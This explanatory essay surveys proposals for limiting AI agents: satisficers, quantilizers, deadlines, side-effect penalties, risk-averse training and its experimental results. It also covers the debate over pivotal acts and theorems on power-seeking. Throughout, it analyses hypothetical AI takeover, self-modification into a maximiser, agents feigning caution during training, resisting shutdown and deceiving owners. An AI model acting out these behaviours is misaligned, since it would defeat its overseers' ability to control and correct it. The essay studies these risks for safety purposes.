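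A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example. Sally, a satisficer whose standard is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows that she would accept the nine:

Staying a satisficer: (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 9) = 8.5

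Becoming a maximiser: (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 10) = 9

Only the second plan meets her standard, so she rewrites herself. Another reader replied that she could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance, one that includes refusing the nine paperclips. That works, but she then acts just as a maximiser would in this game.

Armstrong's title claims more than his argument shows. Sally rewrites herself because she would otherwise fall short, but a satisficer that already has a good enough plan gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. What he does establish is that the satisficing rule doesn't rule it out. Nor does the rule stop the agent from delegating its work to a more ambitious AI system, which might carry on after the satisficer is satisfied. A great many plans may be good enough, including some very harmful ones, and the rule doesn't determine which of them the agent will choose. (The AI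 researcher Alex Turner has proved a result about power-seeking that also covers satisficers.)

An agent that considers ordinary business plans first and takes the first acceptable one will probably be harmless. Its developers can rely on this only if they control the order in which it considers plans, or find some other way to favour ordinary ones.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a way to make AI agents favour ordinary plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a list of possible actions, weighted by something like how likely a human is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility, then picks at random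 from the top 10%, say, instead of taking the best.

Suppose human traders would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% picks at random from the best 100, so each of those has a 1 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 1,000. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was with the humans, so the expected harm is at most ten times what they would have caused. For a quantilizer that uses the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. If human traders would deliberately crash the market once in a million decisions, this quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. A maximiser would crash the market every time if that was the most profitable plan.

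The design also answers part of Armstrong's objection. A human trader is very unlikely to hand the job to an all-powerful maximiser, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do so either.

But its safety depends on the humans it imitates. If one human plan in 100 involves fraud, and fraud pays best, the top 1% of plans all involve fraud. This matters more for an agent that makes money than for one that makes paperclips, because people commit fraud far more often than they try to take over the world.

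Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Risk can build up over many decisions. If each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, then 10,000 independent decisions carry about a 63% chance of at least one crash, compared with about 1% for the human traders. A quantilizer is safest at work that people could nearly do themselves, because the guarantee weakens as tasks get harder. If only one human plan in a billion would achieve the goal, the quantilizer has to choose from roughly the top billionth, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the human level of harm.

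### Deadlines

A deadline removes the agent's reason to start slow plans, such as winning influence over a legislature. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as ways to make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive.

Deadlines also help with recounting, but the wording matters. An agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible has no time to conquer anything first, but after delivering the milk it might use all the world's computers to confirm that it was milk. An agent told to deliver the milk within ten minutes has no reason to keep checking after the deadline, because by then it has either succeeded or failed and checking can't change the result.

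One rather far-fetched exception is an agent that misses its deadline and then takes over the universe to research time travel, so that it can go back and meet the deadline. The more realistic worry is that an agent may be indifferent between all its options once its deadline has passed. It would then have no reason to cause harm or to avoid it, so the developers still have to make it stop.

A deadline also protects people only from plans that take longer than it allows. A year could be a long time for an AI system that works much faster than people do, and a money-making agent might need only minutes to break into a bank. Some of the most valuable work takes years, so a company that wants an agent to build a business will not want it to ignore everything after the deadline.

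Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* combines several limits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. The proposed agent carries out short-term tasks for its users, and it should be able to finish each task in a limited space and time with limited effort. If it notices an ambiguity, it can ask the users what they want, both before and during the task. This seems a sensible way to run an agent, but a limit on effort has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, including programs and other agents it starts.

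### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to make the agent care about changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Its utility is then its success at the task minus a penalty for side effects, which could be measured by how much the world differs from one in which the agent did nothing. This is one way to create the small penalty in the capped example.

Suppose the agent gains 1 point for reaching the $1 billion target and loses a millionth of a point for each person whose life it substantially changes. It would lose only 0.005 points by running a business that affects 5,000 people, but 8,000 points by carrying out a takeover that affects eight billion, so the takeover wouldn't be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed.

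Side effects are hard to measure. An agent that stole every bank's passwords would gain a great deal of power, but it would change almost nobody's life until it used them. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one reader suggested limiting how much energy an agent can use or how much matter it can move. Either limit might stop it from covering the Earth in paperclip factories, but an energy limit that let it run an ordinary business would also let it blackmail an official.

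Penalties can also discourage good effects. If the agent's business develops a drug that saves a million lives, the simple rule above subtracts a full point, as much as the agent gets for reaching its whole target. The agent might even try to undo its good effects, for instance by stopping other companies from copying the drug. Developers could exempt benefits, but then they would have to tell the agent which changes are good, and penalties were appealing largely because they avoided the need to do that. A rough penalty may still be useful for a narrow job where nearly all large side effects would be bad.

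### Risk-averse agents

Most of the recent work is on making AI agents averse to risk. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training them to have roughly this utility function, where w is the agent's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The utility of $100 is about 0.63, that of $400 is about 0.98, and no amount of money reaches 1. The function therefore works like a very low cap that the agent approaches gradually.

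Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. Then:

Takeover: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Cooperation: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

Cooperating is the agent's better option once x exceeds about $393, which is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments by 10% a year. The idea would also work with a much less cautious agent. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be about $3.9 million, which could still be a bargain for the cooperation of a very capable AI system.

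This kind of caution, called constant absolute risk aversion, doesn't fade as the agent gets richer. The hidden $1 billion that made the agent with logarithmic utility far more willing to attempt a takeover would not change this agent's choices.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an agent that barely prefers $1 billion to $1,000 could still be useful for making money, because its caution would apply to its own resources rather than its owner's. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money, and an owner could pay an AI agent in a similar way. This arrangement fails if the agent's final goal is the owner's profit and it values every dollar of that profit equally. It would then treat any resources it controlled as a means to more profit and gamble with them accordingly. Training it to be cautious with its own resources would have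 to change that goal.

As with the cap, the protection disappears when a takeover is more likely to succeed than the peaceful alternative. Here, that alternative depends on the AI system trusting developers to pay. It has good reason to doubt them, because they control almost everything it sees and may test it with fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that developers actually pay AI systems, to build a record of keeping their promises. They accept that payment won't restrain a system nearly certain that a takeover would succeed, but they hope that earlier, weaker systems could reveal their misaligned goals or help with safety research in return for money.

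Forethought, a research organisation, published the proposal. A reader of its newsletter objected that the proposal might remove "warning shots", failed takeovers that could alert people to the danger. If weak systems never rebel, the first system that does may be strong enough to win. The reply was that a system that accepted payment for revealing its misalignment would also serve as a warning, without the damage. That seems right if people believe the evidence, though they may find it easier to dismiss than an attack.

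Caution could also favour a takeover, since an AI would face fewer surprises if it were in control. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this effect is very small and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it.

### How well risk-aversion training works

Developers can safely train an agent only on small gambles, so the proposal depends on whether caution in gambles over $100 carries over to gambles over ruling the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make cautious choices at low stakes and then asked it about astronomically high ones. Before training, it chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, and two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%.

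This is a large effect, since the stakes differed by as much as 98 orders of magnitude. But a model that makes the cautious choice 70% of the time is far from a reliable safeguard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that made the less cautious choice the other 30% of the time would probably make it within a few opportunities.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained four larger models to respond as if they had been given such a description. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles of the main test.

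One test question shows how extreme the intended caution is. The model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing the $70,000

Most sensible investors would get this question wrong. The correct answer is the first gamble, even though it is worth only about $14,000 on average and the second is worth about $679,000.

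When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing percentages with words such as "likely", the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original format. But on the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

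The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which appeared in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a possible problem, and it would be a problem for an agent running a long project. But it might also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient agent has less reason to give up immediate rewards to gain control later.

These results are encouraging evidence that training can change a model's answers to questions about risk. They are much weaker evidence about takeover, because the models were choosing between hypothetical payments and had no opportunity to gain power. The work also comes from a small group of researchers, as Thornley co-authored both experimental papers.

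### Whether training can reliably produce a bounded goal

An agent can understand a limited instruction without having it as a final goal, and its training may have given it a different one. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling an AI system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The reader argued that if the system can understand "ten paperclips", it can understand the rest. This argument about understanding is stronger now that language models follow plain English well.

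Rewarding an agent for reaching a target doesn't necessarily teach it to want only the target. Suppose developers give an agent a reward of 1 whenever it earns at least $1 million. An agent that only wants to earn at least $1 million will get the reward, but so will an agent that wants as much money as possible and usually earns $2 million. The developers can't tell the two apart by their rewards, and those rewards don't steer training towards the first.

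Choices between gambles can distinguish an agent that wants only $1 million from one that wants more, since only the second would give up a guaranteed $1 million for an even chance of $3 million. *Risk-Averse AIs* emphasises that such choices are easy to assess, because a formula is enough to work out which gamble a cautious agent should choose, whereas it can be very hard to judge whether an agent has faithfully followed a complicated instruction. Risk aversion is also a broad target, since an agent can want paperclips, or anything else, and still be safe to deal with if it is cautious enough about resources.

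The remaining difficulty is that an agent might choose cautiously only because it knows it is in training. If it has ambitious goals and understands its situation, it has a reason to give the answers its developers want and wait for a better opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution before an agent is capable of this. As evidence that agents can learn caution quickly, they cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They also suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. A failure would be very informative, but a pass would be less so, because $100,000 is tiny compared with control of the world.

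Owners may also undo the limit themselves. A company whose agent reliably earns $1 billion a year and then stops has an obvious reason to ask for $2 billion the next year. If the agent cares only about the current year's target, its goal is still bounded each year. But if it comes to care about meeting every future target, it has a long horizon, a series of increasingly difficult goals, and a reason to secure whatever it will need to meet them.

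## Pivotal acts as limited tasks for a powerful AI

A company can give its own AI agent a safely limited goal, but that doesn't stop another company from building an agent without limits. Yudkowsky expects that somebody eventually will, and that a single such system could kill everyone. The pivotal act is meant to address this danger. The first group to control a very powerful AI system would give it one limited task that, once completed, would make the world much safer from all later systems.

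### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year timescale excludes actions whose effects would fade. The definition doesn't mention AI, although most of the page's examples involve it. Many people use the term more narrowly, to mean stopping every other project that might build a dangerous AGI.

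An older term, "pivotal event", covered anything that would settle humanity's long-term future for better or worse, including an AI takeover. This confused discussions of questions such as which pivotal act would be easiest, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021, a colleague of Yudkowsky's revised the Arbital page with his agreement, and the page now uses "pivotal" only for good outcomes and calls bad ones existential catastrophes. According to the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" had been on Arbital since 2015 but became popular only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021.

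Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people will want to stretch it and should resist. He imagines a funder who offers grants for AI safety. A researcher daunted by the hard problems might propose a paper on driverless lorries putting drivers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on world growth. If such an indirect effect were enough, nearly any research would qualify for a grant.

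Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal acts, because each would leave the problem of controlling more powerful systems unsolved. Even a well-behaved agent that earned its owner $1 billion and then stopped would not have carried one out.

### The oracle, the uploads and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky's example of a safe but useless system is an AI that only proves theorems. Its operators choose each theorem in advance, a simple program checks the proof, and the operators delete it unread. They learn only that the theorem is provable. This gives the AI very little opportunity to manipulate anyone, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. The system would help mathematicians, and mathematics helps AI safety research, but many other things help that research too. Yudkowsky allows that someone may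 think of a brilliant use for the system, and says MIRI would then make it a high priority.

His main example of a system that qualifies is an AI that can build extremely small and precise machines but can't model human minds in detail. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as computer programs. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives the group 500,000 person-years of work in a year.

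Uploading researchers counts as a pivotal act because it greatly improves their chances of working out how to make a superintelligent system safe, though they might still fail. They would have almost unlimited time to check their work instead of having to race other projects. Unlike the theorem prover, which adds to a large existing supply of mathematics, the device would provide the only uploaded researchers in the world.

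Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. The aces are superintelligent systems, red ones good and black ones disastrous, and the dealing continues until an ace comes up. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards. Companies will build many of these first, but that doesn't make an ace any less likely to follow. A joker that permanently kept all aces out of the deck would matter enormously, though it might not be good. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

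That last case shows how demanding the standard is. If a black ace would kill all eight billion people alive, adding one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome would save 80 million lives on average. Forty separate measures that each added a point would together raise that chance from 50% to 90%, but none of them would be pivotal.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks most safety comes from combining measures like these, and would rather drop the term "pivotal act". In a reply to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he argued that the term encourages people to look for a single heroic action. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but engineers make nuclear plants safe by adding layers of protection throughout the system. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

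Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the lack of precedents shows little, because AGI is also unprecedented. He thought that people who talk about gradual improvement often avoid saying how it would end the danger. Both sides have a point. Layers of protection work well when engineers can learn from small accidents, as the nuclear industry has, but they are less reassuring if nobody could recover from the first serious one. However, people who demand one decisive action can overlook a set of ordinary measures that would be enough.

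### A task that is limited enough and large enough

The idea of a pivotal act also helps in choosing what to build. Yudkowsky asks which act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that and not certain other things. Safety alone is easy to achieve. He points out that Google Maps is perfectly safe, as is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But most tasks that would change humanity's prospects seem to require general abilities, and specifying what the AI must avoid while carrying them out can be very complicated.

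A limited task makes one part of the problem easier, because developers don't have to give the AI the right values for every situation it will meet, as they would if they wanted it to run the world well for ever. If the task is to build a brain scanner, they only have to make sure that the AI builds it, does no serious harm in the process and then stops.

But a pivotal act lacks the two things that made a capped money-making agent fairly safe: an easy target and a takeover that would probably fail. The act is very hard, and an AI that can complete it against opposition may well be able to overpower people. Suppose an AI cares only about completing the act and values success at 1 and failure at 0. The plan its operators approved has a 60% chance of working, because a rival, a government or the operators themselves might interrupt it. If the AI first took control from all of them, the plan's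 chance would rise to 90%.

A dislike of takeover worth 0.05 was enough to deter the money-making agent when its target was easy. Here the same dislike lowers the expected utility of taking control only from 0.9 to 0.85, still well above the approved plan's 0.6. The AI would have to dislike taking control by more than 0.3 to prefer the approved plan. These numbers are invented, but in general a bounded goal gives the least protection on the tasks that most need a powerful AI.

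Some pivotal acts also have no obvious end. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what would stop people from making new computer chips after an AI had destroyed the old ones. If the AI would keep watching and destroy those too, its limited task becomes permanent, and it has a lasting reason to protect itself and its access to every country. Building a brain scanner is better in this respect because the AI can finish. But the uploaded researchers would then have a huge advantage over everyone else, so people would have to trust them instead of the AI.

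### Yudkowsky's debate with Richard Ngo

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed these questions in writing with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Yudkowsky thought that even in the best case, there would be a period of only three months to two years in which just a few groups had a dangerous level of AGI. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would destroy the world by making its system more powerful. An early group would therefore have to use its system to prevent this. He didn't believe that people could prevent it without AI, because if they could, they could already do so.

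His example was an AI that makes microscopic machines to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He used it to convey roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and how unacceptable politicians would find any act that was sufficient. He wasn't recommending it, because the machines would have to operate all over the Earth without hurting anyone, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align with its developers' intentions. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it, so his position is difficult to assess because nobody can check whether that act really is easier.

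Ngo suggested a less aggressive act: having AI make progress on alignment faster than people could. He expected AI systems to become much better than humans at understanding the world before they became much better at seeking power. Evolution shaped human brains to survive in harsh conditions and compete with other people, but hardly at all to do science. If developers instead train an AI mainly on scientific questions, it might be an outstanding scientist without having large ambitions or being able to pursue them for long.

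Yudkowsky replied that related abilities are hard to separate. A system that learns to drive red cars will nearly be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that. He also thought alignment research was a particularly dangerous task to give an AI, more so than designing tiny machines, because it would involve writing AI code and understanding human psychology in great detail.

He conceded that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems by learning a vast number of fairly shallow patterns, without the kind of reasoning that leads to takeover. If one such proof could save the world, he would immediately make that his line of research. But as with the theorem-proving oracle, he couldn't see what to do with the proof.

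Ngo also proposed training AI systems only on tasks that last a few hours or days, so that they would lose track of what they were doing if left to run for a month. Yudkowsky accepted that limits like this were a reasonable precaution, but doubted that short training tasks would reliably produce them. As he remembered it, one language model had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. He again asked what anyone would do with an AI weak enough to be safe.

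Ngo had asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of such progress. But Claude is a general-purpose model that writes software as well as helping with proofs, which fits Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars. The proof leaves open whether anyone could safely ask an AI to solve alignment, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a similar check for a plan to control superintelligent systems.

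### Whether a weaker system would do

Yudkowsky later argued that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes his reasoning. According to Yudkowsky, stopping every other group from building AGI takes a great deal of power, because those groups don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Only a system that can do things its makers could not work out for themselves would be powerful enough, and such a system can't be kept safe by being weak. Yudkowsky considered having GPT-4 post scientifically sound arguments on Twitter, but dismissed the idea because it wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

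People may have failed to stop dangerous AI projects because they lack agreement, rather than because they lack the ability, as the argument assumes. Governments already have the power to close data centres. A fairly weak AI might help persuade them to do so by demonstrating the danger, or help inspectors check that companies were complying. Such an AI would be much weaker than one that could defeat those governments. Yudkowsky doubted in 2022 that governments would act, but he could be wrong about the politics even if he was right about the technology.

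People's views on pivotal acts also depend heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is without one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that would carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes the danger completely. Two people who agree on what the AI would do could still disagree about whether to switch it on. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely without the attempt would expect it to cut the risk by more than half, while someone who puts that risk at 10% would expect the attempt to quadruple it.

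### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe AGI isn't enough if the world lets others build unsafe ones. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first group to build safe AGI should therefore use it to shut down the rest by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held that view, and many who joked about it.

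He argues that the conclusion leaves out everyone outside the company. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential people who had not believed in the danger. They can then help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to wait until the last minute and then do everything itself.

Critch also thinks that planning such an act would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company would have to hire people willing to break the law and attack their competitors. Other organisations would distrust it, and as the staff grew, they would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If they acquired a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Competitors who learned of the plan through departing employees would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and might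 cut corners to build a powerful AI first.

He thinks humanity should have some means of disabling computers in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies developing and controlling it. He considers it especially reckless to have an AGI direct the attack, since the AGI might be deceiving its owners.

One reader agreed about the drawbacks but thought Critch had misjudged his opponents. People who favour pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which few institutions take the danger seriously, and telling them it is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. As the reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This was a fair challenge in 2022. It has become less persuasive as more governments have taken an interest in AI risk, though they are still far from an enforceable agreement.

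In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many institutions bring about the change together instead. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies each designed, built and approved different parts. He expects a shared process to be safer because it can happen gradually, and easier because it causes less alarm. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult, and assumes for the sake of argument that the system would work.

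In a scathing reply, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing their leaders. He said he had chosen the example of destroying GPUs to be honest about how frightening any sufficient plan would be, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. Other readers objected that a program that could recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough for the AI to hack, and that a false alarm might lead to an attack on equipment in another country.

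These are good objections to the immune system, but they don't show that acting alone would be better. One company that destroyed the world's chips would face the same questions about monitoring and resistance, with fewer allies. When another reader asked why the authorities wouldn't arrest the company's staff and seize its AI, Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to solve the political problem. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that a small country could withstand pressure from larger ones.

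Bensinger was more sympathetic to shared processes, but he objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. If the world does need one, he wants people to have spent years thinking about it openly instead of improvising. He also distinguished a choice that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided any harm the tests might have caused, but the lack of testing caused much more. A cautious AI company could likewise avoid causing a catastrophe that a careless company then causes. His argument supports discussing pivotal acts, but it doesn't answer Critch's point that a company's rivals may react badly if they learn that it is planning one.

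### How much time a pivotal act would buy

Many of the proposed acts would gain time. Delay isn't enough by itself, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that would postpone AGI by a few years or decades. Bensinger replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is long enough if a second project would make the world safe within that time.

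Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, argues that the people in charge might not use the time even if they had plenty. He imagines a group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence and built an AI that uploads them and removes every outside threat. They plan to think for as long as necessary before launching a second AI, which will shape the future permanently. As a precaution, they test each new enhancement on only a quarter of the group. The most recently enhanced quarter realises that the enhancement has changed its members' values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude this quarter from all further decisions, so its members have a strong reason to get the second AI launched quickly. They are also the cleverest people in the group, and probably the most persuasive.

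They would have to give the second AI whichever goal was already popular, and that goal might have an undiscovered flaw. Cederborg gives a real example, a published proposal to base an AI's goal on what humanity as a whole would want, with representatives negotiating on each person's behalf. The proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and this went unnoticed for years. People who can build an AI that faithfully pursues a goal aren't necessarily good at spotting what is wrong with the goal.

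The story depends on a long series of assumptions, as Cederborg acknowledges. He tells it in detail to show that removing outside competition doesn't guarantee careful thought. His second example is much easier to imagine. Suppose that launching the final AI requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the side that currently has one is shrinking every year. That side has good reason to launch the AI while it still can, even if everyone would benefit from waiting. Running researchers at 10,000 times normal speed wouldn't help, because their disagreements would speed up along with their research.

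### What MIRI has advocated since 2024

MIRI once placed more hope in using an aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous ones than in getting governments to do it. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said its new top priority was public communication and policy change, though it still supported some technical research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

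MIRI's leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI's leaders expected. In case governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI also wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

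In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications. According to MIRI, the agreement mainly limits the scale of AI training and restricts certain kinds of research. In May 2026, the institute argued that catastrophe will most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and in October it updated a memo on China's statements in favour of international AI governance.

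A treaty of this kind is much closer to Critch's shared process than to one company acting in secret, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a powerful AI. Its supporters still have to answer Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about who would do the monitoring and what would happen to countries that refused. The draft at least includes specific limits on computing power that critics can examine. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* reaches a similar conclusion because AI companies don't appear to be planning pivotal acts. If they aren't, aligning one company's AI won't stop another company from building a dangerous one, and only worldwide regulation of hardware or data will.

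A treaty might not be pivotal by Arbital's standard. Arbital's page lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and a halt that governments could abandon would be less secure. A treaty would also need a plan for using the extra time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a senior colleague at MIRI, have favoured enhancing human intelligence first, then having the smarter people work on alignment. Arbital counts a large enough enhancement as a potential pivotal act, so this plan keeps part of the original idea, but governments rather than an AI would stop rival projects.

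*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, supports efforts to slow AI development but disagrees with campaigners who would give up nearly all technical safety work to pursue them. It argues that learning to make AI systems safe is well worth the effort even if alignment is hard, and that the safety of systems that do alignment research is particularly important. Such research is close to the task Ngo proposed in 2021, which Yudkowsky thought too dangerous to attempt first.

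## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Suppose an AI agent has to press one of two buttons. The red button shuts it down for good, which is a single outcome. The green button keeps it running and lets it choose among three other outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent values, so assume that its values are drawn at random, with each of the four outcomes equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four require the green button, so the agent presses green with probability 3/4. If the green button led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

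Most of the theorems on power-seeking are more careful versions of this argument. They attracted attention because they seem to show that an agent would avoid shutdown even if it had no survival instinct and nobody had given it a bad goal. But the probability that the agent prefers to keep running drops to 1/2 if chance picks one of the three outcomes after it presses green, because it then has to compare shutdown with the average of the three (as long as high and low values are equally likely). The probability also drops to 1/2 if the three outcomes differ only in something the agent doesn't care about, such as the colour of its casing. Even when the probability is 99/100, the preference might be slight, and nothing in the case involves taking anything from people.

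### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use no random draw in their theorems. They describe a universe of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows a plan that maximises this sum.

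Suppose one region contains a town, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it may tie up resources for a while but leaves the agent with more than it started with, as building solar panels can. If a cheap lunch doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan for the other regions, at least one of its best plans includes harvesting resources from the town. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere, all of its best plans include harvesting.

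An agent can care a little about the town and still harvest its resources. Suppose the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the town is worth 5 to the agent, and the town's resources would let the agent gain 8 elsewhere. All of the agent's best plans then harvest those resources. If the gain elsewhere were 3, the theorem wouldn't settle whether they do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend that unit to turn another 0 into a 1. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. In a region it does care about, it turns bits into 1s and burns most of what is left. Both regions change, so anyone who valued the original pattern would lose it.

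The paper acknowledges that its mathematics is easy and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. But the theorems are useful because they make explicit the conditions under which the argument holds. The most important condition is that taking resources must use up little of what the agent already has. The agent in the model trades with people as long as trade gets it more than force would, so a town with a good police force may be quite safe from it. The model also gives the agent nearly perfect knowledge and places it outside the universe it acts on. Nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds that possibility.

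### Optimal policies

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They apply to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives the reward that a reward function assigns to each one. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted.

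Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. The formula is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The total would grow without limit as agents became more patient, so the fraction turns it into something like an average per period.

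Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same random reward for ever, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. By this definition the second agent is in a more powerful position, although it may have no influence over anyone.

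The theorems rely on symmetry instead of a particular random draw. In the two-button example, an agent whose rewards are 3 for shutdown and 0, 1 and 2 for the other outcomes shuts down. But the same four rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent keeps running. The split is 18 to 6 for any four different rewards, so whenever a reward function favours shutdown, most rearrangements of its rewards don't.

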